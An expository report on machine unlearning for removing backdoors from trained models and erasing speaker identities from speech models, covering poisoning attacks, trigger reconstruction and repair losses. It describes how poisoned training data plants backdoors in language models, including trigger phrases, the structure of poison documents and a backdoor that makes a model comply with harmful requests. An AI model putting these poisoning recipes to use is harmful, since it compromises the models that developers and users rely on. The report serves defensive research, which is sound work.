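# Unlearning backdoors and speaker identities in trained models

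## What backdoors, speaker identity and unlearning are

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses something it learned, without retraining it from scratch. The computer scientists Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015, and privacy law drove most of the early work. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to ask an organisation to delete the personal data it holds on them. This is called the right to erasure, better known as the right to be forgotten. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning*, point out that deleting records from a database achieves little once the organisation has trained a model on them, because the model still carries patterns drawn from those records. Training a new model on the remaining data would remove the patterns, but repeating this for every request costs too much when the model is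 large.

Researchers have since applied the same methods to other unwanted content in models, including backdoors and speaker identity. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Speaker identity here means a speech model's ability to copy a certain person's voice, or the traces of that person left in the model.

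### Layers, losses and gradients

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a probability for each of several classes. It does this in layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers that the previous layer produced, multiplies it by a table of weights, adds an offset and applies a simple non-linear function:

$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Here $a_i$ is the list of numbers, or vector, that layer $i$ outputs, called its activations. Hidden activations are those of the layers between input and output. An embedding is a vector of activations that compactly describes the input, with similar inputs lying close together. A speaker embedding describes a voice, so two recordings of the same person give vectors that are close together, while recordings of different people give vectors that are far apart. Speaker similarity is the cosine of the angle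 between two such vectors, and is at most 1. Every embedding network has its own scale, so a similarity of 0.6 from one network can't be compared with 0.6 from another.

Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers. Classifiers mostly use the cross-entropy loss,

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat{y}, y) = -\sum_k y_k \log \hat{y}_k$$

where $\hat{y}_k$ is the probability that the network gives to class $k$, and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. The sum therefore shrinks to minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct class. A network that gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1; at a probability of 0.01 the loss is about 4.6.

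The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Ordinary training lowers the loss by repeatedly moving every weight a small step against the gradient. Gradient ascent, the crudest way to make a network forget chosen examples, moves the weights the other way so that the loss on those examples rises.

### How poisoned data plant a backdoor

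*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gives a much-cited example using images. A hypothetical customer pays an outside firm to train a network that recognises American traffic signs, or downloads one already trained. An attacker at the firm takes photographs of stop signs from the training set, pastes a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto each sign, and changes the label from "stop" to "speed limit". The network then trains as usual on the altered images together with the ordinary ones.

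The attacker doesn't need to change the network's design. The loss is lowest when the network outputs "speed limit" for the doctored images and "stop" for ordinary photographs of stop signs. Only the sticker separates the two groups, so gradient descent finds weights that detect the sticker and let it override the rest of the picture. The customer tests the network on clean photographs and finds nothing wrong.

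The attacker wants a high attack success rate and high clean accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted (its abbreviation, ASR, also stands for automatic speech recognition). Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model classifies correctly. A defender who has repaired the network also needs the triggered accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that the network classifies correctly, because the attack success rate can drop to zero while the network still misclassifies those inputs. This can happen through trigger shifting, where the repaired network stops taking the stickered stop sign for a speed limit sign and starts taking it for a warning sign.

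The same method works on text. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) gave language models a backdoor triggered by three rare words in a row, "Toska Meraki Tartle". After these words the model should write "MY NAME IS BOB", whatever the text was about. They took ordinary web pages, cut each one after 25 to 50 words, and added the trigger followed by the sentence about Bob. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), with a cross-entropy loss over all possible next tokens, so a doctored page affects it much as a relabelled photograph affects an image classifier. Other backdoors in the same study switch the output to French or put it in capitals.

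Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of normal text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 such documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens.

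In smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues again found that the absolute number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share. In one, the backdoor switched the language of the output. In another, it was added during fine-tuning, the later and shorter training that adapts a finished model, and made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The from-scratch runs stop at 13 billion parameters, so applying the figure of 250 to anything larger is an extrapolation. Even so, developers can no longer assume that a large volume of clean text would dilute an attack on a big model, which makes repair after training more pressing.

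### Three ways of protecting a speaker

A voice identifies a person, and recordings of speech also reveal age, health, origin and much else, so they fall under the GDPR. Engineers have taken "protecting the speaker" to mean three separate tasks.

The oldest approach is to alter the recording. This is the classical meaning of speaker anonymisation, and the VoicePrivacy challenges, competitions that began in 2020, have given it a standard form. Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge*, describe it as a game between a user and an attacker. The user passes each utterance through an anonymisation system before sharing it. The output has the same words and, since the 2024 edition, the same emotion, but it sounds like someone else, a pseudo-speaker who may not exist. The system must process each utterance independently and may not rely on labels that identify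 the speaker.

The attacker has some genuine recordings of the people of interest and a copy of the anonymisation system. The attacker uses that copy to disguise the recordings in the same way, trains a speaker-verification system on disguised speech, and looks for matches. The organisers score privacy by the equal error rate. They set the verification system's threshold so that it wrongly matches different speakers at the same rate as it misses the same speaker, and report that rate. A higher rate means a better disguise. *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan*, by Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues, keeps this task and adds a stronger attacker and a second track in which one system has to handle French, Spanish, English and German.

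Anonymisation of this kind protects the recordings that pass through it. It does nothing about an untouched recording, and a few seconds of one are enough for zero-shot text-to-speech, which is speech synthesis that copies a voice from a short sample, including voices it never met in training. Hence the second task, to stop the generator from copying a given voice. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, call it speaker identity unlearning and state it as two conditions on the changed model $\theta^-$. The model receives a voice sample $x$ and a text $y$. For a speaker $r$ whom it should still serve, and a speaker $f$ whom it should forget,

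$$\theta^-(x^r, y) \approx \hat{x}_y^{\,spk=r}, \qquad \theta^-(x^f, y) \approx \hat{x}_y^{\,spk \neq f}$$

In words, the model reads the text aloud in the voice of $r$ when given a recording of $r$, and in some voice other than that of $f$ when given a recording of $f$. Kim and colleagues add that the substitute voice should not be a fixed distortion, because if the model only raised the pitch, anyone could recover the original voice by lowering it.

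Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*, pursue the same goal and explicitly distinguish it from anonymisation. Their name for it may be confusing in this report, because here the defender does the "poisoning". They prefer changing the weights to putting a filter in front of the model, because anyone with the weights can leave the filter out.

The third task concerns speech recognisers, which turn speech into text. They output only words, but their hidden activations can retain features of the people whose speech they were trained on. An outsider may exploit these features through membership inference, which tries to tell whether a particular person's data or a particular example was used in training. *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (Ok, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recogniser adapted to recordings from a clinical study, where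 showing that someone was in the training data could identify that person as a patient.

The goal is to remove the traces of the forgotten speakers while the recogniser still transcribes everyone, including those speakers, as well as it would transcribe a stranger. Transcription accuracy is measured by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words in the reference text. Some earlier work on recognisers instead made the system fail on the forgotten person's speech, which gives worse service to the people who asked for privacy.

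The second and third tasks change the model but not the recordings. They are the main concern here, and from here on "speaker anonymisation" usually refers to what a model stores or produces.

### The formal definition

Let $D$ be the training data and $A$ the training procedure, so that $A(D)$ is the original model. The forget set $D_f$ is the part of $D$ whose effect someone wants removed, and the retain set $D_r = D \setminus D_f$ is the rest. A forget set can be as small as one recording or include all of one speaker's data. In *Speech Unlearning*, Cheng and Amiri (2025) call removing one recording "sample unlearning" and removing all of a speaker's data "class unlearning". The retrained reference model is $A(D_r)$, which is trained without the forget set.

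An unlearning algorithm $U$ takes the original model and the forget set and returns a changed model. It is exact if its results follow the same distribution as $A(D_r)$. The definition speaks of distributions because training involves chance: the starting weights and the order of the examples are random, so two runs on identical data end in slightly different models. Exactness is rarely within reach for large networks, and most work settles for an approximate version with two tolerances, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. For every set $R$ of possible models,

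$$\Pr[A(D_r) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[U \in R] + \delta$$

$$\Pr[U \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A(D_r) \in R] + \delta$$

where $U$ stands for the model that the unlearning algorithm returns. If both tolerances are zero, the two distributions coincide. With small positive values, someone who inspects the finished model can hardly tell whether it came from unlearning or from honest retraining.

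A model can forget data in this sense and still perform well on the forget set. A model retrained without a particular photograph may still label it correctly because it was trained on many similar ones, in which case the unlearned model should too.

To get there, developers usually continue training the original model for a short while on a loss with two parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_r}\big[\mathcal{L}_r(x;\theta)\big] + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_f}\big[\mathcal{L}_f(x;\theta)\big]$$

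The first term, the retain loss, preserves the model's performance on what it should still do. The second trains the model to forget the target, and the weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. If $\lambda$ is too small, the target remains, and if it is too large, the model loses other abilities too. *Revisiting the Past* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2025) describes many unlearning methods with an objective of this form. It puts the weight on the retain loss instead, but only the relative weight of the two terms matters.

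Most of the novelty in unlearning methods is in the choice of $\mathcal{L}_f$. Using cross-entropy with its sign reversed gives gradient ascent. Using ordinary cross-entropy with a corrected label trains the network to classify a stop sign with a sticker as a stop sign. For a speech generator, the term can measure the distance between the output and speech in another voice. For a speech recogniser, it can penalise hidden activations that reveal the speaker's identity.

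### Removing the influence of data or removing a behaviour

That objective does not include the retrained reference model $A(D_r)$, so a developer can minimise the objective and still produce a model far from the reference. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the developer's goal.

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, argue that the literature conflates two problems. Untraining, as they define it, undoes the effect of having trained on particular examples, while unlearning removes the whole pattern that those examples represent. They illustrate this with a set of simple shapes, from which someone wants to forget two circles and a star. A model retrained without those three still recognises the two circles, because it learns from the many other circles in the set, but fails on the star, because few stars are left. This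 is the right outcome for untraining, but unlearning would require that the model no longer recognise any circles or stars.

Let $S^{\text{full}}$ be all the training examples that show the behaviour, and let the forget set $D_f$ be some of them. Untraining aims at $A(D \setminus D_f)$ and unlearning at $A(D \setminus S^{\text{full}})$. These targets are the same when the forget set is complete, but otherwise they can differ greatly. If the model would have behaved the same without the examples in $D_f$, untraining should leave it as it is, while unlearning may have to change it a lot.

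Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, make a similar distinction but swap the names. They reserve "unlearning" for the removal of a precisely specified forget set, judged against retraining, and say that making a model refuse, suppress or overwrite something should go by other names. Because "unlearning" is used for both goals, it is safer to use "data-influence removal" for matching a model that never saw certain examples, and "behaviour removal" for stopping a model from doing something, whichever data it learned this from.

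Backdoor repair is mostly behaviour removal, and Triantafillou and colleagues classify it that way. The owner of the traffic-sign network wants it to read stickered stop signs correctly and cares little whether its weights resemble those of a network trained without the poisoned images. Retraining without those images would also work if the owner could identify them all, but it fails when some are missed.

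This applies even more to voice copying. A zero-shot generator can imitate people whose voices were not in its training data, so retraining it without a speaker's data does not stop it from copying that speaker. The ability comes from thousands of other voices, so there is no natural $S^{\text{full}}$ to remove. Triantafillou and colleagues limit their definition to behaviours traceable to a specific part of the training data, and copying a particular voice seems to fall outside it.

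The recogniser is the mixed case. Ok and colleagues start from the right to be forgotten and use the retrained reference model as their standard, as in data-influence removal. But they look for traces of a speaker in recordings that the recogniser never trained on, and their method acts on the voice as a feature of the hidden activations rather than on each file's contribution. The legal right applies to a person's data. A generator that no longer copies someone's voice may still have gained part of its general skill from that person's recordings, and a GDPR erasure request could concern that part.

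## Finding the trigger, the poisoned examples or the affected neurons

A forget loss requires a forget set, which the owner of a backdoored network rarely has. The customer in the BadNets example has a traffic-sign network and perhaps a few hundred clean photographs. They don't know whether the network has a backdoor, what the trigger looks like, or which class it makes the network predict. They have to find this out before they can erase anything.

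Between 2019 and 2024, researchers developed the main methods for finding triggers, poisoned examples and affected neurons. Most of this work used image classifiers that are small by current standards. The choice of method depends on whether the defender has the network and some clean images, the full training data, or a few poisoned examples. Language models need other methods, some of which work without the trigger.

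### Reconstructing the trigger

To make a clean network read every photograph as a speed limit sign, an attacker would have to change a large part of each picture. In a backdoored network a small sticker is enough. In 2019 Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, built a detector on this difference. They describe a possible trigger by a pattern $\Delta$, which gives the colour of each pixel, and a mask $m$, which gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1 for how far the pattern covers the picture underneath. The altered picture is

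$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m \odot \Delta$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. For each class $y_t$ in turn, the defender solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta} \; \sum_{x \in X} \ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + \lambda |m|$$

Here $X$ is a set of clean images, $f$ is the network, $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, and $|m|$ is the sum of the mask values, roughly the number of pixels covered. The first term is small when the network assigns all the altered images to class $y_t$, and the second keeps the trigger small. Gradient descent changes only the mask and the pattern, not the network's weights. The defender adjusts $\lambda$ during the optimization so that the network still assigns more than 99% of the altered images to $y_t$.

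This search returns a candidate for every class, backdoor or no backdoor, so the defender has to compare their sizes. If $s_k$ is the size of the candidate for class $k$, its anomaly index is

$$\frac{|s_k - \mathrm{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \cdot \mathrm{median}_j\,|s_j - \mathrm{median}(s)|}$$

The denominator is a measure of spread that a few extreme values barely affect. The constant scales it to match a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. Wang and colleagues treat a class as infected if its candidate is unusually small and its index is above 2. All six of their backdoored networks had an index above 3, and the clean versions all stayed below 2. In a network that recognises 1,283 faces, the test flagged the infected class and 23 clean ones. Searching that network took 5.2 hours, or 1.3 hours with a shortcut that drops unpromising classes early.

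The model is then trained to ignore the reconstructed trigger. Wang and colleagues took a tenth of the training images, stamped the trigger on a fifth of those, left the labels correct and trained for one epoch (one pass through the data). On traffic signs this cut the attack success rate from 97.40% to 0.14%, while clean accuracy fell from 96.51% to 92.91%. The same training with clean images alone left the attack success rate at 95.69%, so the repair depended on having the trigger. An inexact copy also worked in one face recogniser, where the attacker's square covered 576 pixels and the reconstruction only about 171. Training on the reconstruction cut the attack success rate from 97.03% to 6.09%.

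The outlier test fails when the infected class no longer stands out. On traffic-sign images of 32 by 32 pixels, this happened when the trigger was larger than 14 by 14 or the attacker had infected more than 8 of the 43 classes. With many classes infected, the search itself still worked, and training on the candidates for all 43 classes cut the average attack success rate to 2.83%. A defender willing to lose some accuracy could therefore skip the test and patch every class.

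Representing a trigger as a mask and pattern is a deeper limitation. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that reconstruction methods had assumed a fixed pattern of pixels. These methods miss triggers such as a change in the style of the whole image, because no single pattern reproduces it.

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense with Machine Unlearning*, kept the fixed-pattern assumption but replaced the single candidate with a whole distribution of triggers. Their method, BAERASER, trains several small generator networks for each class. Generator $G_i$ turns random noise $\delta$ into a trigger, and its loss on a batch of $b$ clean images is

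$$\frac{1}{b}\sum_{x}\Big(\max\big(0,\; \varepsilon_i - F(x + G_i(\delta))[y_p]\big) - \eta H_i\Big)$$

where $F(\cdot)[y_p]$ is the probability that the suspect network gives to class $y_p$. The first part reaches zero once that probability is at least $\varepsilon_i$, and each generator has a different threshold between 0 and 1. The term $H_i$ estimates how varied the generator's output is, which discourages it from producing one pattern over and over.

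Some of the generated patterns will be ordinary adversarial noise, which makes a network misclassify one picture but hardly affects others. To exclude these, Liu and colleagues keep only patterns that make the network assign a large enough share of a batch to the class in question. They then erase the remaining patterns from the network with a form of gradient ascent.

Liu and colleagues report an average reduction of 99% in the attack success rate in their abstract, but their detailed results vary between datasets. On handwritten digits, the rate fell from 99.74% to 0.87% with almost no loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it fell from 99.26% to 8.18%, and clean accuracy fell from 83.92% to 74.71%. The erasure step probably caused much of that loss, since the last reductions in attack success lowered accuracy more than the early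 ones did. The clean images used for the repair came from the test sets, which may make the results look slightly better than they are.

### Isolating poisoned examples during training

A defender who trains the network on data from an untrusted source can instead look for the poisoned examples in that data. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images with each of nine attacks and tracked the loss on poisoned and clean images separately. The loss fell much faster on the poisoned images under every attack, and under six of them it was almost zero after two epochs. The network learns the trigger quickly because it points to the same class every time, whereas ordinary images of a class, such as photographs of dogs, vary a good deal. An attacker could make the trigger harder to learn, but would then need more poisoned images.

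Throwing out the low-loss images after a few epochs still doesn't work. The loss curves are averages, so some poisoned images have a high loss and slip through, and for some attacks 50 or 100 are enough to plant the backdoor. If the defender waits longer, many clean images reach a low loss too. Li and colleagues therefore widen the gap artificially by training on

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathrm{sign}(\ell(x,y) - \gamma)\cdot \ell(x,y)\big], \qquad \gamma = 0.5$$

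Training proceeds as usual while an image's loss $\ell$ is above 0.5. Below 0.5, the sign flips and training raises the loss again. A cross-entropy of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of about 0.61 on the given label, so the network's confidence on clean images stays moderate. Poisoned images still end up below the threshold because their loss drops so quickly.

After 20 of the 100 epochs, the defender sorts all images by loss and sets aside the 1% with the lowest loss. If a tenth of the data is poisoned, at least nine tenths of the poisoned images stay in the training set. The method still works because the defender applies gradient ascent to the isolated images in the remaining epochs, which breaks the link between the trigger and the attacker's class faster than the remaining poisoned images can restore it. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 97.73%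 to 7.69%. Average clean accuracy was 84.76%, about four points lower than for a network trained on clean data.

The method worked less well against triggers that blend a second image faintly into the whole picture. These still succeeded 16.23% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 24.59% on traffic signs. Li and colleagues suspect that such triggers resemble flaws that also occur in clean photographs. The method also requires control of the training run, which a customer who downloads a finished network doesn't have.

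### Training against the worst perturbation

That customer could skip the question of which class the attacker chose. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, look for the one change $\delta$ that does the most damage to all the clean images at once, and train the network to withstand it:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le C} \; H(\delta,\theta), \qquad H(\delta,\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta), y_i\big)$$

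The inner problem raises the loss on the correct labels $y_i$, so the defender doesn't need to know the attacker's target class, and there may be more than one. The only assumption about $\delta$ is a limit $C$ on its size. The formula is similar to that of ordinary adversarial training, except that all images share one perturbation instead of each getting its own, because a trigger works on any image. Neural Cleanse is a special case that solves the inner problem once, class by class, and then solves the outer one.

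The obvious procedure is to alternate: find the worst $\delta$, update the weights against it, and repeat. When Zeng and colleagues ran this 20 times with an existing method for finding shared perturbations, the attack success rate fell slowly and erratically, with large differences between runs. One cause is that the existing method adds up perturbations made for single images, and these can cancel out. The other is that the inner search stops before it reaches the true maximum. The correct gradient for the weights then has two parts:

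$$\nabla_\theta H(\delta(\theta),\theta) + \big(\nabla \delta(\theta)\big)^{\!\top} \nabla_\delta H(\delta(\theta),\theta)$$

The first part describes how the loss responds to the weights when the perturbation is held fixed. The second part adds the effect of the weights on the perturbation. The second part vanishes at a stationary point of the inner problem, where $\nabla_\delta H$ is zero, but it remains if the search stops before reaching one. The I-BAU algorithm estimates $\nabla\delta(\theta)$ from second derivatives of $H$ and includes it in every update. Zeng and colleagues report that I-BAU was more than 13 times faster than the most efficient competing method against single-class attacks, and that it still worked with 100 clean images.

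### Finding the affected neurons

Gradient ascent can also help locate backdoor neurons. If the defender uses it to ruin a backdoored network's performance on clean images, these neurons tend to react differently from the rest. Reconstructive Neuron Pruning, as the survey *How Secure is Forgetting?* (2025) describes it, first unlearns a few clean images at the level of single neurons. It then recovers performance on the same images at the level of filters, which are groups of weights that respond to one visual feature. The contrast between the two steps reveals the backdoor neurons, which the defender then prunes.

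In *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples*, Min, Pham and Sun (2024) retrain the suspicious neurons instead. Their example is a CIFAR-10 network with a blended trigger, a clean accuracy of 93.47% and an attack success rate of 99.92%. They raise the loss on a small clean set until accuracy on it drops below 20%, which takes a few epochs. Then they measure how far each final-layer neuron's weights have moved and look for outliers, again using deviations from the median. Neuron 0 scored 23.20 and neuron 6 scored 12.43, both above the threshold of 3.5, so both count as suspicious.

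The final layer has one neuron for each class, and the attacker's target was class 0, so the search had in effect found the target. Neuron 6 represents the frog class. Min and colleagues think it is also part of the backdoor, but it could equally be a false alarm.

They next restore the original network, so that the damage from gradient ascent disappears, and give the suspicious neurons $S$ fresh random weights. The network then trains on the clean set with the loss

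$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x),y)\big] + \mu \sum_{i \in S} \cos\big(w_i, w_i^{\text{old}}\big)$$

The cosine term penalises a neuron if its weights $w_i$ point in the old direction again. In the example, the attack success rate fell from 28.09% after three epochs to 0.49% after eight, with a clean accuracy of 90.43%. The reset changed only 1,026 parameters, but the later training adjusted the whole network.

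Min and colleagues also compared several defences using clean data equal to 1% of each training set. The table gives each defence's average results over 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 and 9 on traffic signs. Fine-pruning, the oldest method in the table, removes neurons that contribute little on clean images and then continues training.

| Defence | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Change in clean accuracy (points) | Attack success, traffic signs | Change in clean accuracy (points) |
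|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.18% | – | 94.85% | – |
| Fine-pruning | 25.41% | +0.72 | 39.97% | +5.84 |
| I-BAU | 50.33% | −10.44 | 40.48% | −34.64 |
| Reconstructive Neuron Pruning | 6.60% | −9.61 | 13.44% | −5.41 |
| Unlearning and relearning | 1.23% | +0.66 | 2.54% | +5.18 |

The I-BAU results are far worse than those Zeng and colleagues reported, even though the defender here had 500 clean images on CIFAR-10. Min and colleagues ran a shared benchmark's version of I-BAU but tuned the learning rate of their own method for each dataset, so the gap may partly reflect tuning. The apparent gains in accuracy on traffic signs come from a single attack that had left the original network at 42.56% accuracy. Repairing that network added more than 50 points. Over the other eight attacks, unlearning and relearning lowered accuracy by about one point on average.

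### When the defender knows only part of the poison

Sometimes a defender has the training data and has found some poisoned images in it, but can't be sure of having found them all. Goel and colleagues named this problem corrective machine unlearning in 2024. If the forget set holds only the known poison, the reference model, which is retrained without the forget set, still learns the backdoor from the poisoned images left in the retain set. Any method that protects performance on the retain set has the same problem.

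Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Potion*, measured how well retraining without the known poisoned images removes a backdoor. They poisoned between 0.2% and 2% of the images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and varied the share of those images that was known from 10% to 100%. They scored accuracy on images containing the trigger as a percentage of the accuracy of a network retrained without any poison. An untouched backdoored network scored 18.24%, presumably in part because some of the triggered images really belong to the attacker's class. Retraining without the known poisoned images reached only 40.68% on average.

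Their alternative builds on an earlier method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, which edits the weights directly and never trains on the contaminated data. For each weight $\theta_i$ the defender computes its importance $\Omega_i$ for the whole training set and $\Omega_i^f$ for the known poison. Where the ratio between the two is high, the weight shrinks:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \min\!\left(\frac{\Omega_i}{\Omega_i^f},\, 1\right)\theta_i \quad \text{if} \quad \Omega_i^f > c\,\Omega_i$$

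A partial list of the poisoned images can be enough because they share a trigger, so the weights that detect it in the known images also detect it in the unknown ones. The undiscovered poisoned images barely affect $\Omega_i$ because it is an average over a training set that is almost entirely clean.

The earlier method removed much of the poison (83.41% on the same scale) but cost 5.68 percentage points of accuracy on average, and sometimes as much as 20. Schoepf and colleagues suspected that it was shrinking weights that the network needs. An error that puts $\Omega_i$ close to zero makes the ratio enormous, whatever the weight does. The version they started from derives importance from the squared length of the network's output vector, and squaring makes extreme values more common. They use the plain length instead:

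$$\Omega_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \left|\frac{\partial \, \|f(x_k;\theta)\|_2}{\partial \theta_i}\right|$$

Schoepf and colleagues also change how the threshold $c$ is chosen. They lower it in small steps and stop when the network's agreement with the attacker's labels on the known poisoned images has dropped to a fifth of its starting value. Reducing agreement to zero would damage the network, since some poisoned images have the right label by chance. A defender would normally lower $c$ until accuracy on the retain set suffers, but that set still contains undiscovered poisoned images with the attacker's labels, so a repaired network that classifies them correctly appears to be getting worse.

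With both changes, the score rose to 93.72% and the loss of accuracy fell from 5.68 to 1.41 points. With only one known poisoned image, the score was 68.01% but varied a lot between experiments. For 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, the whole procedure took about 11 seconds, compared with 141 seconds for retraining.

A defender may lack even that one image and have only a mistake to go on, such as a photograph of a stop sign that the deployed network misread. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, trace such a mistake back to the training data with influence functions. These estimate how much a training example $z_i$ contributed to the prediction on a test example $z_{\text{te}}$:

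$$\mathrm{Infl}(z_i, z_{\text{te}}) = -\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_{\text{te}})^{\top}\, \mathbf{H}^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_i)$$

where $\mathbf{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The raw scores turned out to be unreliable, so Li and colleagues look at how they change. They give the misread photograph a random label, blur it, rotate it or shift its colours, and compute the scores again. This breaks the link between the photograph and the poison, so the scores of poisoned training images drop nearly every time. Those of clean images move in no consistent direction. The defender flags an image if its score falls sharply under almost all of the alterations.

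Retraining without the flagged images brought the attack success rate below 5% in all six combinations of three attacks and two datasets. The next best detection methods did so in only three. However, the method also flagged many clean images. For a patch trigger on CIFAR-10, it found 99.1% of the 500 poisoned images, but only 17.6% of the images it flagged were poisoned, so it flagged roughly 2,800 in total.

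How much of the poison a defender must find depends on the attack. Triggers hidden in the frequency pattern of the whole image survived unless the defender found nearly all the poisoned examples, but simple patch triggers could be removed without finding every one. Against Witches' Brew, an attack that subtly alters training images without changing their labels, the method found only 19.4% of the poisoned images on CIFAR-10. Removing those images stopped the attack completely, but when Li and colleagues removed the other 80.6% instead, the attack still succeeded every time.

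They also tested their lists with five erasure methods. Retraining worked well even though the lists included some clean images by mistake, as did a method that needs less compute because it continues training the existing network. Selective Synaptic Dampening removed the poison but damaged the network, since it also tried to erase the influence of those clean images. Together with the *Potion* results, this suggests that dampening suits a short list with few errors, while retraining suits a long list that misses very little.

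### When the target is a voice

Developers can skip most of this search when a speaker asks to be removed, because the speaker can supply a short recording. Having that recording is roughly like being given the trigger for a backdoor. It is still unclear how closely a voice must match the recording to be erased, because the same person sounds different from one recording to the next and other people may sound very similar.

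## Loss functions that remove a known trigger

If the owner of a backdoored network has the trigger, or a reconstruction close enough to set off the backdoor, they can add it to as many clean inputs as needed to create the missing forget set. They can then choose a loss that pushes the network away from the attacker's answer or one that pulls it towards the correct answer. These losses have different gradients, and the networks they produce may respond quite differently to the trigger.

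### Gradient ascent on triggered examples

Let $x^t$ be the input $x$ with the trigger added, $y$ the correct class and $y^*$ the attacker's class. Gradient ascent with a retain term looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_r}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{x^t\sim D_f}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x^t),y^*)\big]$$

To remove a known trigger, the two-part unlearning objective can use cross-entropy with its sign reversed as the forget loss. Training then lowers the probability that the network assigns to the attacker's class on triggered examples.

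Anti-Backdoor Learning uses this objective in its second stage, after isolating the 1% of training images with the lowest loss. These images form $D_f$ and the rest form $D_r$. Each expectation is an average over its own set, so the second term can outweigh the poisoned images left in $D_r$. If the attacker poisoned a tenth of the data, the isolated images make up the whole second average, while the poisoned images left in $D_r$ make up only about 9% of the first.

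Li and colleagues tested the limits of this approach by poisoning half of CIFAR-10 while still isolating only 1% of the images. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 4.98% when the trigger was a sticker, and to 27.28% when it was a second image blended into the picture. With 70% of the images poisoned, the success rate was 5.02% for the sticker and 62.28% for the blended image.

Li and colleagues also compared gradient ascent with other uses of the isolated images, again with a sticker on a tenth of CIFAR-10. Gradient ascent reduced the attack success rate to 3.04%. Shuffling the labels of the isolated images left it at 30.23%. Discarding those images left it at 99.12% when the network was fine-tuned on the rest, and at 11.21% when it was retrained from scratch on the rest. Most of the alternatives fail with 1% of the images isolated, so this test isolated 20%, at least half of which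 must have been clean. That makes the comparison somewhat unfair to the label-based methods. The gradient ascent result is identical to the one they report elsewhere for 1%.

The second stage, gradient ascent, depends on the first to find the poisoned examples by their low loss, which does not work for every kind of model. *Setting the Trap* (2023) reports that pretrained language models learn the features of their main task before those of the backdoor, whereas image classifiers learn the backdoor first. In these language models, low loss is therefore a poor guide to which examples are poisoned, and attack success stays high after the ascent.

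### How ascent moves a trigger to another class

Li and colleagues measured attack success and clean accuracy. Neither metric measures which class the repaired network assigns to an image with the sticker, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss suggests that this class may well be wrong.

The last layer of a classifier outputs a score $z_k$ for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The loss on the attacker's class is therefore

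$$\ell = -\log p_{y^*} = -z_{y^*} + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The derivative of the second part with respect to $z_k$ is $p_k$, and the first part contributes $-1$ for the attacker's class alone:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_{y^*}} = p_{y^*}-1, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = p_k \quad (k \neq y^*)$$

Gradient ascent lowers the logit of the attacker's class and raises every other logit in proportion to that class's current probability, so the most probable of the other classes gains most. The correct label $y$ does not appear in the update.

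In this example, a network gives a triggered image the probabilities 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, with the attacker's class first. If the logits could move on their own, repeated steps of size one would have the following effect.

| Class | Probability at the start | Change in logit, first step | Probability after 8 steps | Probability after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's class | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
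| Second | 0.06 | +0.06 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
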